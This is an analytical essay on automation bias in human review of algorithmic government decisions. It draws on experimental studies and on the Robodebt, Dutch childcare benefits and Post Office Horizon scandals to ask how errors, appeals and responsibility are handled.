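The experiments compared an algorithm with a human expert, so they measured whether people trust machines more than other sources of advice. The results offer only limited reassurance about error detection, because people who trust both too much would show no difference in trust and still miss the error.

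In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers tended to follow the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Such reviewers can correct mistakes that seem odd to them, but will probably approve those that reflect their own prejudices.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what happens when the AI discriminates. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or loan and chose one from each pair. A third decided alone, a third received recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality,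 and a third received them from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. They chose the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Even this weak influence changed the overall pattern. Those who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

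It is unclear whether the participants failed to recognise the discrimination or chose to accept it. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. This fits the rival explanation, which emphasises incentives and hierarchy, better than it fits moral distance.

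In Gaudeul and colleagues' data, participants' own preferences affected their choices, but no more with an AI than without one, so there was no sign that the AI amplified individual prejudice. The data therefore give only limited support to their conclusion that people followed the discriminatory AI more when it shared their preferences.

### Errors in newer AI systems

Much of the older research on automation bias involved cockpits, control rooms and risk scores. Chatbots can answer almost any question fluently, and their errors may look just like their correct answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer tools, though how strong it is and how long it lasts seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

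*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India (ASHAs) on straightforward questions, such as when a child should be vaccinated. Although the workers already knew the subject matter, they accepted 58.7% of a chatbot's incorrect answers, compared with 84.7% of its correct ones. More experienced and better educated workers seemed less likely to accept wrong advice.

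*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were less likely than the general public to follow incorrect AI advice when identifying objects. After adjustment for other differences, the cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, against 18.2% for the public. The experiment does not show whether military training, motivation or the type of person who becomes a cadet explains the difference.

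*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first on their own and then after seeing an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved their estimate across an important threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. In 29 of these the change corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The rate of harmful changes was about 7% with or without time pressure, but under time pressure the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the share of the AI's errors that misled a pathologist must have been higher.

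*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that trust in chatbots and familiarity with them both lowered participants' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong, though trust raised it when the chatbot was right. An agency that hires enthusiastic users to check an AI system might therefore get quick reviewers who miss more errors.

Much of this evidence comes from people with little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all used specialists on tasks from their own field. This is a reason for caution in applying laboratory error rates to officials, although the Indian health workers were also answering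 questions from their own field.

### Caring and still missing the error

A reviewer may approve a wrong decision because they are indifferent to the person affected, or because they are tired, lack a document, or have seen so many correct decisions that they no longer expect a wrong one. Moral distance can explain only the errors that reviewers miss but would catch if they cared more, given the same information, time and authority. When Michigan staff applied a rule that treated silence as fraud, more concern for the claimant would have helped only if they had been free to depart from the rule.

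ASHAs live in the communities they serve, and few public workers are closer to the people they advise. They still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. The answers concerned test scenarios, and the workers might have been more careful with a real child. But working closely with patients every day had not given them a general habit of checking.

The same failure also occurs when nobody could get hurt. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI's readings of tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Those who had to supply the right reading whenever they marked one as wrong left more of the AI's errors in place than those who only had to mark it. People can leave a wrong number in a table without disengaging morally, and a benefits officer may be doing much the same thing when they approve a wrong debt because correcting it means filling in a long form. However, an officer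 who was thinking about the claimant might fill in the form anyway.

Reviewers may also be more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. They had no reason to care less about the rare targets. In 10,000 images, people would miss about 30 of 100 targets at the lower rate and 350 of 5,000 at the higher one. If reviewing decisions works similarly, a more accurate system would harm fewer people through its errors, but reviewers would be less likely to notice each error.

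An agency could test whether moral distance affects how many errors reviewers catch. It could give reviewers files containing known errors, let half of them hear a recording of the claimant that adds no new facts, and give some of the others an extra payslip. If the reviewers who heard the recording caught more errors than those who received neither, concern for the person would be a good explanation. If only the reviewers who received the payslip caught more, the problem would be missing information.

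### What has improved detection

People are less likely to follow a machine's recommendation blindly if they decide before seeing it, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Recording that first decision also lets an agency see when the machine changed a reviewer's mind. But the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first, and they still abandoned 38 correct answers. Under this method reviewers must do the whole task themselves, so automation saves much less time, and the method is unpopular. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their over-reliance on an AI.

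Explanations only sometimes help reviewers catch errors. *Trusting the Tool* recounts that they can increase over-reliance, and that they help mainly when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out from scratch. The other results fit this fairly well. Explanations did not change how much the Dutch police officers trusted recommendations. The European professionals saw how much each characteristic, including gender, had contributed to an applicant's grade, and still shifted their judgments toward the discriminatory AI's. By contrast, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that led from a chatbot's statement to the analysis behind it. People rated incorrect statements least accurate when they had these citations, more accurate when they had only the computer code, and most accurate when they had no explanation. A link to the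 payslip would probably help a benefits officer more than a paragraph on why the system suspects fraud.

Asking a chatbot follow-up questions is a weaker check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small group of participants who did this with ChatGPT did not become more accurate overall, although a few wrong answers became right. Some took a good explanation as a sign that the answer was correct. Participants were more likely to investigate when the chatbot contradicted itself, so an agency might benefit from running the same case twice and showing reviewers any disagreement.

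Making corrections easier can also increase false alarms. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who only had to mark errors found more of them than those who had to supply a correction, but they also rejected more correct readings. Their overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 68% for the other group. Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If wrongly approving a debt does far more harm than needlessly sending it back for review, an agency should accept some extra false alarms and make objecting easy.

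Planting errors is the most direct way to measure reviewers' performance. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage, then shows screeners whether they caught them. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. But *Bias in the Loop* found that the number of AI errors on the first three screens made no difference to how people reviewed the next seven, so early exposure alone may not help much.

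A benefits office could mix 100 files with known errors into a month's work. If reviewers caught half, their true catch rate for such errors would probably be between about 40% and 60%. Staff would spend time on fictional cases, and someone would have to make sure no real family received a letter because of one. The test would also cover only mistakes its designers thought of. Michigan's managers would have been unlikely to plant a case in which averaging wages was the mistake, because they believed averaging was correct.

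An agency with a fixed number of staff can give reviewers more time per case only by reviewing fewer decisions. If it halves the number reviewed, reviewers have to recognise more than twice the share of errors in the cases they see for the agency to catch more overall, unless it is good at choosing which decisions to review. A team that reviews everything and recognises 30% of errors would then have to recognise more than 60%. The pathology experiment gives no reason to expect that large a gain from removing time pressure alone. Extra time could make a bigger difference where reviewers need a payslip or a telephone call to recognise the error, provided that they can use the time to obtain that evidence.

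## How complaints and appeals do or do not change a faulty rule

If reviewers inside an agency miss a wrong decision, the person affected can still complain or appeal. A successful appeal normally leads to case correction, where the agency fixes that one decision, rather than rule correction, where it changes the rule or software that keeps producing such decisions. For example, when the Australian health department raises someone's home care funding after a review, it leaves the algorithm unchanged.

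### What appeals can fix

Suppose an agency makes N decisions and a share e of them are wrong. People contest a share c of the wrong decisions, and the appeal body puts right a share k of those. The number of errors left standing is:

N × e × (1 − ck)

Suppose a faulty rule makes 30,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong. If people appeal 5% of those errors and win 60% of those appeals, they correct 900 errors and leave 29,100.

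| Change | Errors left standing |
|---|---|
| None | 29,100 |
| Twice as many people contest their decisions | 28,200 |
| The appeal body puts right every contested error | 28,500 |
| Both of these | 27,000 |
| The agency changes the rule, and the error rate falls to 3% | 2,910 |

Appeals alone would do as well as the rule change only if more than 90% of the people with wrong decisions contested them and everyone who did so won.

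The same arithmetic looks different to an agency that needs to save money. If each error is a false debt of $4,000, roughly the average under Robodebt, losing 900 appeals costs the agency $3.6 million. It can still pursue the other 29,100 people for $116.4 million. Losing appeals is therefore cheap, provided that the agency does not have to apply the result to anyone else.

Changing a faulty rule protects people in future but does not help those with old decisions unless the agency reopens their files. Even when appeals correct few cases, a handful may be enough to reveal a faulty rule if somebody reads them for that purpose.

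### Robodebt: winning the case and losing the rule

Australians could appeal a Robodebt debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal after an internal review. The tribunal was independent and could replace an agency's decision with its own, and social security appeals had two tiers. LSJ reports that from 2016, first-tier members set aside debts based on averaged income, and that a decision of 8 March 2017 explicitly found the method unlawful.

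Terry Carney, who worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years, made several of these rulings. He found that recipients did not have to produce payslips to avoid a debt, and that averaging was insufficient evidence of one. He told the Royal Commission that the Department of Human Services (DHS) usually "rapidly appealed" rulings that threatened a major policy, but never appealed one that found a robodebt unenforceable, according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023).

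The first-tier rulings stayed unpublished without an appeal to the second tier, where the case and its findings would have become public. A tribunal decision settles only the case in question, so DHS could accept each defeat, cancel that person's debt and average the next person's income. According to *Like reading your own obituary* in The Canberra Times, the Commission found that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

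It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate, though the effect on the next recipient would have been the same either way. The break with the usual practice of appealing suggests that someone wanted to keep the rulings quiet. But the Commission also found that the departments had no systematic way of examining tribunal decisions. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

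In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that replaced the one responsible for Robodebt, said that earlier governments had "effectively neutered" the tribunal. That fairly describes the tribunal's effect on the scheme, since its decisions did not correct the faulty rule, but people who won their cases still escaped their debts.

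The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a better chance of correcting the rule, because the office can investigate a whole scheme. It opened an investigation in January 2017 and published its report that April. The report recommended that DHS communicate better with recipients, but did not address whether averaging was lawful. This was partly because officials misled the office about the legal advice, though the Commission also faulted the Ombudsman's own processes. The government later cited the incomplete investigation as an independent inquiry in the scheme's favour, which made the rule easier to defend.

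Two lawsuits finally forced a decision on the rule. In early 2019, Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. Whatever the motive, correcting her case let the department avoid a ruling on the rule. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish the debt demanded from her.

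The government had stopped raising debts on averaged income alone about a week before that declaration. The litigation had led it to seek the Solicitor-General's opinion, which agreed with what tribunal members had been saying for more than two years. The court cases therefore had much of their effect before the judge made any order. A class action settled in 2020 extended the correction to past cases, with refunds of more than $720 million on about 430,000 debts, according to LSJ.

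The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the departments identify significant tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier social security decisions that raise important legal or policy questions, and that agency heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who would keep a log of communications with the agency. Publication looks the most useful of these measures because lawyers and journalists could then count the government's defeats themselves, whereas bringing rulings to senior officials helps only if those officials are willing to act on them.

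### The Netherlands: the court that agreed with the tax office

In Australia the department ignored tribunal members who had read the law correctly. In the Netherlands the highest administrative court, the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, supported the tax office against parents, holding for years that the law required the all-or-nothing rule on repayments. Some lower courts, including one in Rotterdam in 2013, tried a milder reading, but the higher court consistently overruled them.

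k was therefore close to zero for a parent who had made a small mistake and objected only to the size of the repayment. More appeals would not have helped, and each defeat gave the tax office another judgment to cite as proof that it had no choice. Parents could address judges in person at hearings, so distance alone seems unlikely to explain why the court upheld the rule for so long.

The Council of State also advises the government on bills. Its advisers had warned in 2004, when the childcare law was still a proposal, that leaving out a hardship clause could lead to "grave injustices", but the government left it out.

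The national ombudsman examined the tax office's conduct as well as the law. His August 2017 report on the 232 families in the Hawaii case described how the office left objections unresolved for long periods, sometimes years, while obstructing parents who tried to apply again. Such delays can ruin a family even if its objection eventually succeeds. In 2013 the ombudsman had criticised the treatment of people in debt to the state, and in 2015 had called for more attention to individual circumstances. But the ombudsman could only recommend changes, and the all-or-nothing rule remained in place for two years after the 2017 report.

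Parliament had helped create the problem. After the Bulgarian fraud became public in 2013, both chambers unanimously passed a tougher fraud law within about six months, although the state secretary for finance had warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people. A few members, especially Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, later did much to expose the scandal, but ministers repeatedly withheld information from them, saying it contained officials' personal opinions on policy.

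The members got around this partly with outside help. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for many of the Hawaii parents, could see the same treatment in file after file. Journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained and published internal documents. This gave Omtzigt and Leijten specific questions to ask, which are harder to evade than a general request for information.

On 23 October 2019 the highest administrative court reversed itself in two judgments, although the relevant law had not changed. It held that the law did allow the tax office to decide how much to reclaim, and that the office had to consider whether the consequences were disproportionate. Until then, the court had treated like cases alike, as courts normally should, and so had repeated an early mistake. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, it accepted that parents had not received the legal protection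 they were entitled to expect. Its president said that the judges had put too much weight on legal consistency.

### Horizon: "nobody else has this problem"

Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches of the Post Office, a company owned by the British state. From 1999 the Post Office equipped the branches with Horizon, an accounting system whose faults could make cash appear to be missing. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for such shortfalls and could prosecute them itself.

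Subpostmasters were both Horizon's operators and its victims, so moral distance cannot explain why they failed to correct its errors. They had every reason to find the errors, and many knew that something was wrong, but they could not examine the software. Helpline staff told many of them, including Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, that nobody else had the problem. A subpostmaster who believed this had to assume that she had made a mistake or that one of her employees was stealing.

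The Post Office had records from every branch and could have seen that the claim was false. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, notes that there were reportedly more than 900 Horizon convictions between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, an increase from about eight a year to more than 50. An increase this large at least called for an independent check of the software, even if managers could have taken it as a sign that the new software was exposing old thefts.

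The isolation ended when people outside the Post Office brought the cases together. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, helped found a campaign group the same year. He and 554 others sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls.

Even then, convicted subpostmasters had to appeal individually. Over the next four years or so, the courts overturned only about a hundred convictions. Parliament then quashed hundreds more through a single statute, which took effect on 24 May 2024. Because the statute did not depend on the facts of each case, the government accepted that it might also clear some people who had stolen money. It judged that risk preferable to making innocent people wait longer.

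Some people still waited a long time to have their convictions overturned. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998. The letter overturning her conviction arrived in February 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Debates between Baroness Kidron and Lord Beamish during the 2024 Parliament* (2026).

Other convictions fell outside the statute. Capture, an earlier accounting program that the Post Office distributed on floppy disks, also had faults, but the people convicted on its figures, in fewer than 30 cases, must still appeal one by one. The first case to reach the Court of Appeal concerns a subpostmaster who has died, and the Post Office is opposing the appeal. The benefits department also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and by July 2026 critics were accusing the department of delaying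 its review, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### The presumption that the computer was working

A change in English law in 2000 made Horizon's figures harder to challenge in court. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer-produced document as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had argued that prosecutions could fail on technicalities under the old rule.

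Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In practice, subpostmasters had to explain Horizon's faults to a jury when they could point only to the shortfalls, Computer Weekly reports. The prosecution used those same shortfalls as evidence of theft. The Post Office and Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known bugs, which could have given the subpostmasters other evidence of faults.

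The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993 the House of Lords held that a store detective's evidence was enough to show that a shop's tills had been working, and somebody from Fujitsu could probably have given similar assurances about Horizon. According to DIGIT, the government argues that the injustice came from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and that a different presumption cannot stop a party from misleading a court. This argument is correct but incomplete, because when the defendant has to raise the first doubt, a prosecutor can win by withholding the bug reports.

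By December 2026 the presumption still appeared to be in force. The government had asked for evidence on reform between January and April 2025. Its proposed reform would cover accounting programs and fraud-detection software, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings, which appear in so many prosecutions that requiring extra proof could slow the courts. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption. Her amendment, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

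She withdrew the amendment after the justice minister offered to deal with the problem through court rules and guidance to prosecutors. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, accepted this but pointed out that it left the presumption in place. He also cited the minister's own comparison with other countries, such as Germany, where a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. Baroness Kidron asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. Any new rules will make little difference unless they give defendants a way to do so. The rules do not seem to have changed so far.

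### Why the pattern stayed hidden

In all three scandals, the individual had to disprove the agency's claim. This is unfair, and it also gives the agency inaccurate information about how well a rule works. If a recipient cannot find an old payslip, the agency records a debt. If a subpostmaster repays a shortfall from her savings, the Post Office's accounts then balance. Neither case appears as an error in the agency's statistics, so a faulty rule can seem to work well because its victims lack evidence.

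Each person also saw only their own case, while the agency had all of them. Publishing the Australian tribunal's rulings, or telling subpostmasters about each other, would have let outsiders notice what the cases had in common. Overseers with a wider view still had to get information from the agencies. The Ombudsman needed the departments' legal advice, Dutch members of parliament needed internal documents, and the criminal courts needed the Post Office's bug reports.

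An agency can find a faulty rule much sooner than its critics can. If 30% of decisions are wrong, an agency that properly investigates 100 chosen at random will probably find between 21 and 39 errors. DHS did not need a new sample, because it had already found in a 2014 analysis that averaged debts were usually inaccurate. These agencies mostly lacked a reason to look, or to act on what they had found. This favours the rival explanation, which emphasises incentives, over moral distance.

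### How long the courts took

Courts and ombudsmen helped to end all three scandals. They succeeded where employees such as Colleen Taylor in Australia and Sandra Palmen in the Netherlands had failed, partly because the agencies could not overrule a court.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the practice | July 2015 | About 2004 | 1999 |
| A clear public or official warning from outside | Tribunal ruling, March 2017 | Ombudsman's report, August 2017 | Press reports, 2009 |
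| Decisive correction | Government concession during Federal Court litigation, November 2019 | Ruling by the highest administrative court, October 2019 | High Court judgment, December 2019 |
| Time since the warning | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 2 months | Over 10 years |
| Time since the start | 4 years 4 months | About 15 years | About 20 years |

The choice of warning dates is somewhat arbitrary, and choosing earlier ones would make the response look slower. Horizon convictions had also stopped several years before the High Court's judgment, so the judgment mainly helped people already convicted. The Australian Government accepts that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful.

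These cases may still make outside correction look more reliable than it is. They became scandals because somebody eventually exposed them, and nobody can count the faulty rules that remain unexposed.

A faulty rule can be corrected much faster. HMRC stopped opening new Child Benefit enquiries less than three months after the full rollout began, following press reports and without a court ruling. Many of the families in Northern Ireland had returned home through the Republic of Ireland, so journalists could see what their cases had in common. A Robodebt recipient with missing payslips had no similar clue that the rule was at fault.

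## Who feels responsible, and who is held responsible

Courts and journalists eventually got the faulty rules changed, but changing a rule does not settle who should answer for the old one or show whether the people who applied it felt responsible at the time. That feeling matters because people who feel responsible for a decision have more reason to check it.

### Responsibility for a drone crash

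Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how having a choice affects how responsible people feel. They recruited 280 people online to oversee a simulated delivery drone, and analysed 274 after excluding six. Each person watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as a low battery or strong wind, and then had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. A simulated AI left all six available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for the others. Participants could also reject every action, but rarely did.

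In the first nine videos, one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed out that action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People left with one action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The group with one action also saved more drones and decided faster, while the other three groups did about equally well.

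The design guaranteed the better performance, because the only available button was always the right one. A real system would sometimes grey out the right action. Suppose it left that action available in 95 of 100 emergencies, and that people choosing freely from six actions chose it in 60. The single button would save 35 more drones, but its operator could not save the other five. Restricting operators therefore makes the outcome safer while the software is more reliable than they are, but it removes the human check on the software's remaining errors.

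Participants who had a choice felt more responsible for the final crash, even though nobody could have prevented it. An agency could exploit this by giving operators a second button that does nothing useful, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Participants with one button judged their position more accurately. Their lower responsibility ratings need not be moral disengagement in Bandura's sense, because they had no other way to act. All the groups were equally remote from the drone, so the difference in ratings came from how much control participants seemed to have, not from distance.

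The evidence is thin in other ways. Faas and colleagues measured felt responsibility with one questionnaire item after one crash, which hurt nobody, and the participants were not trained overseers. The researchers did not measure whether people who felt less responsible went on to miss more errors. The abstract reports that opinions of the AI's responsibility were the same in every group, but the results include a significant difference.

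*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same participants, shows that those with only one action also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful. Both gaps widened over the ten videos. Among people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy on the seven-point scale was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. The researchers did not vary felt autonomy independently, so people may have felt more autonomous because they were doing well.

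Operators who can no longer make a decision themselves may try to influence it in other ways. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the data to regain influence over the result. Aged care assessors might do the same by slanting their answers.

### Four accounts of where responsibility goes

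In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to identify who is responsible for the outcome. Thompson proposed judging each official by what they did, what they knew and how free they were to do otherwise. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation, because both approaches spare the individuals who contributed.

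Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine has enough control over its actions to deserve blame for them, because the machine can change its own rules while it operates. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmer cannot foresee which target the weapon will choose, the commander does not control the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Because Sparrow thought that someone must be justly responsible for deaths in war, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

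Johannes Himmelreich replied in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that commanders do control whether the weapon causes harm, because they are in command. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, also look beyond the machine's last action. One of Matthias's examples is a toy that learns its way around a house and knocks over a child. A manufacturer that sold the toy without testing whether it could do this is responsible for that decision, however unpredictable the toy was.

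This reply works well when people had reason to expect some harm of that kind. It is weaker if the manufacturer tested the toy thoroughly and the accident was unlike anything in the tests. In that case, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, though the manufacturer could still owe the family compensation.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is about people who receive more blame than they deserve. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the system. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the control room staff, although a misleading indicator light had suggested that an open valve was closed.

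Rubel and colleagues' own concept, agency laundering, concerns people who use a process to avoid explaining themselves. Their simplest example has no computer in it. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject, appoints a committee that is sure to agree, and then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. Someone launders their agency if they meet five conditions, which the philosophers also apply to schools in Houston that fired teachers on the basis of a scoring system called EVAAS:

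1. They are morally responsible for some matter. The school district was responsible for hiring and firing.
2. They give something or someone else a part in causing the outcome. The district used EVAAS scores in its decisions.
3. They present that thing or person as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of students' progress.
4. This hides how much they themselves caused. Students' progress is a poor measure of one teacher's work, but the district's defence drew attention away from its decision to treat it as one.
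5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened. Teachers heard that they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A department head who appoints a committee out of a commitment to democracy needs to explain only the decision to appoint it. Rubel and colleagues also find no laundering in Wisconsin's courts, where judges may consult a risk score when sentencing but must support the sentence with independent reasons.

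| If this account fits | Investigators should find | Blame should fall on |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Many people who each contributed a little | The organisation, or its leaders as a formality |
| Responsibility gap | A machine whose behaviour nobody could have foreseen or controlled | Nobody |
| Moral crumple zone | An operator with little control over the system | That operator |
| Agency laundering | Someone in charge who used a system or process to hide their own part | The system or process, until the person's part comes to light |

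Thompson and Matthias wrote mainly about who deserves blame, so the predictions about who would actually receive it are partly an inference.

### Australia: corruption findings without prosecutions

The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. The NACC at first declined to investigate. After hundreds of complaints, its inspector found the decision flawed because the NACC's head had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The investigation that followed, Operation Myrtleford, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and ended in March 2026.

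The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services (DHS), told officials at the Department of Social Services (DSS) in 2015 that the planned online system would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by leaving out legal advice from 2014 and suggesting that it had concerned a different proposal.

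Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution. Withnell admitted to the NACC that he had always known the proposal involved averaging, and that he had written the changes that made it look otherwise. Wilson admitted that she had probably left out the legal advice. The NACC can compel witnesses to give evidence like this, but prosecutors cannot then use it against them. The investigator thought that without the admissions, a jury would have had reasonable doubt.

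The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four: the former minister Scott Morrison, the former DHS head Kathryn Campbell, and the officials Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino. Monash Lens reports that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department's advice. But in September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission had announced that Campbell breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times, including by failing to make sure that DHS sought legal advice in 2017 and by not responding adequately to some whistle-blowers.

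Campbell was one of 12 people who breached the code, on 97 occasions between them. Her successor, Renée Leon, breached it 13 times, including by telling the Ombudsman in 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". Eight of the 12 had already left the public service, so nobody could punish them, and a ninth retired before a penalty could take effect. The remaining three faced reprimands, fines or demotions. The others only have to disclose the finding, when asked, if they seek public service work within five years.

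The government paid far more than any official did. On top of refunding the debts, it paid about $112 million under a class action settlement that the Federal Court approved in 2021. The judge, Bernard Murphy, thought a blunder more likely than deliberate wrongdoing. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. After a $35 million commission to the company that funded the case, they would receive an average of roughly $3,500 each if the rest were all paid out.

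The new settlement also covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have knowingly or recklessly misused their power. Beach approved the settlement in June 2026 and, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, called the scheme "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". But because the government settled this claim, no court has tried it or decided which officials or ministers knew that the debts were unlawful.

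### The Netherlands: a resignation, and parents still waiting

Dutch politicians accepted responsibility more visibly. The entire cabinet resigned in January 2021. One minister, Eric Wiebes, left at once instead of staying on as caretaker, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former minister for social affairs, stepped down as Labour Party leader. But the same four parties formed the next government, again under Prime Minister Mark Rutte. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories* calls the resignation hollow for this reason, and because the government later proposed wider data-sharing to detect wrongdoing.

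The finance ministry reported the tax office to prosecutors in 2020 for possible discrimination and because officials might have demanded money they knew parents did not owe. Prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation. They saw no evidence that officials had committed these crimes, and the tax office, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution. They considered the failures a matter for politics. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million that December, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another.

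Compensation depends on a new round of individual decisions by the state that wronged the parents. Those it recognises as victims receive at least €30,000, and those with larger losses can claim more. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents, but many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses. The September 2025 memo about missing documents shows that even then parents could not always see the files they needed.

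### Which account fits?

A responsibility gap, in which a machine does something nobody could have foreseen, is a poor explanation for Robodebt. Averaging is simple arithmetic, and by 2014 DHS had evidence that it produced errors. The corruption findings are about people who deceived others about the system.

The Dutch risk model comes closer, because its weights kept changing and the ministry could not work out how much each indicator had added to a score. But staff chose nationality as an indicator, and even without knowing exactly how the model reached a score, they could have compared the people it selected with everyone else who applied.

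The problem of many hands fits both countries better. According to SBS, the Australian taskforce found that no single person was wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures. It could still list what each person had done, which supports Thompson's view that involving many people makes individual responsibility harder to establish but does not remove it. The Dutch resignation resembles the collective answer Thompson distrusted, because ministers accepted responsibility together and it was largely left to parliamentary inquiries to explain who had decided what.

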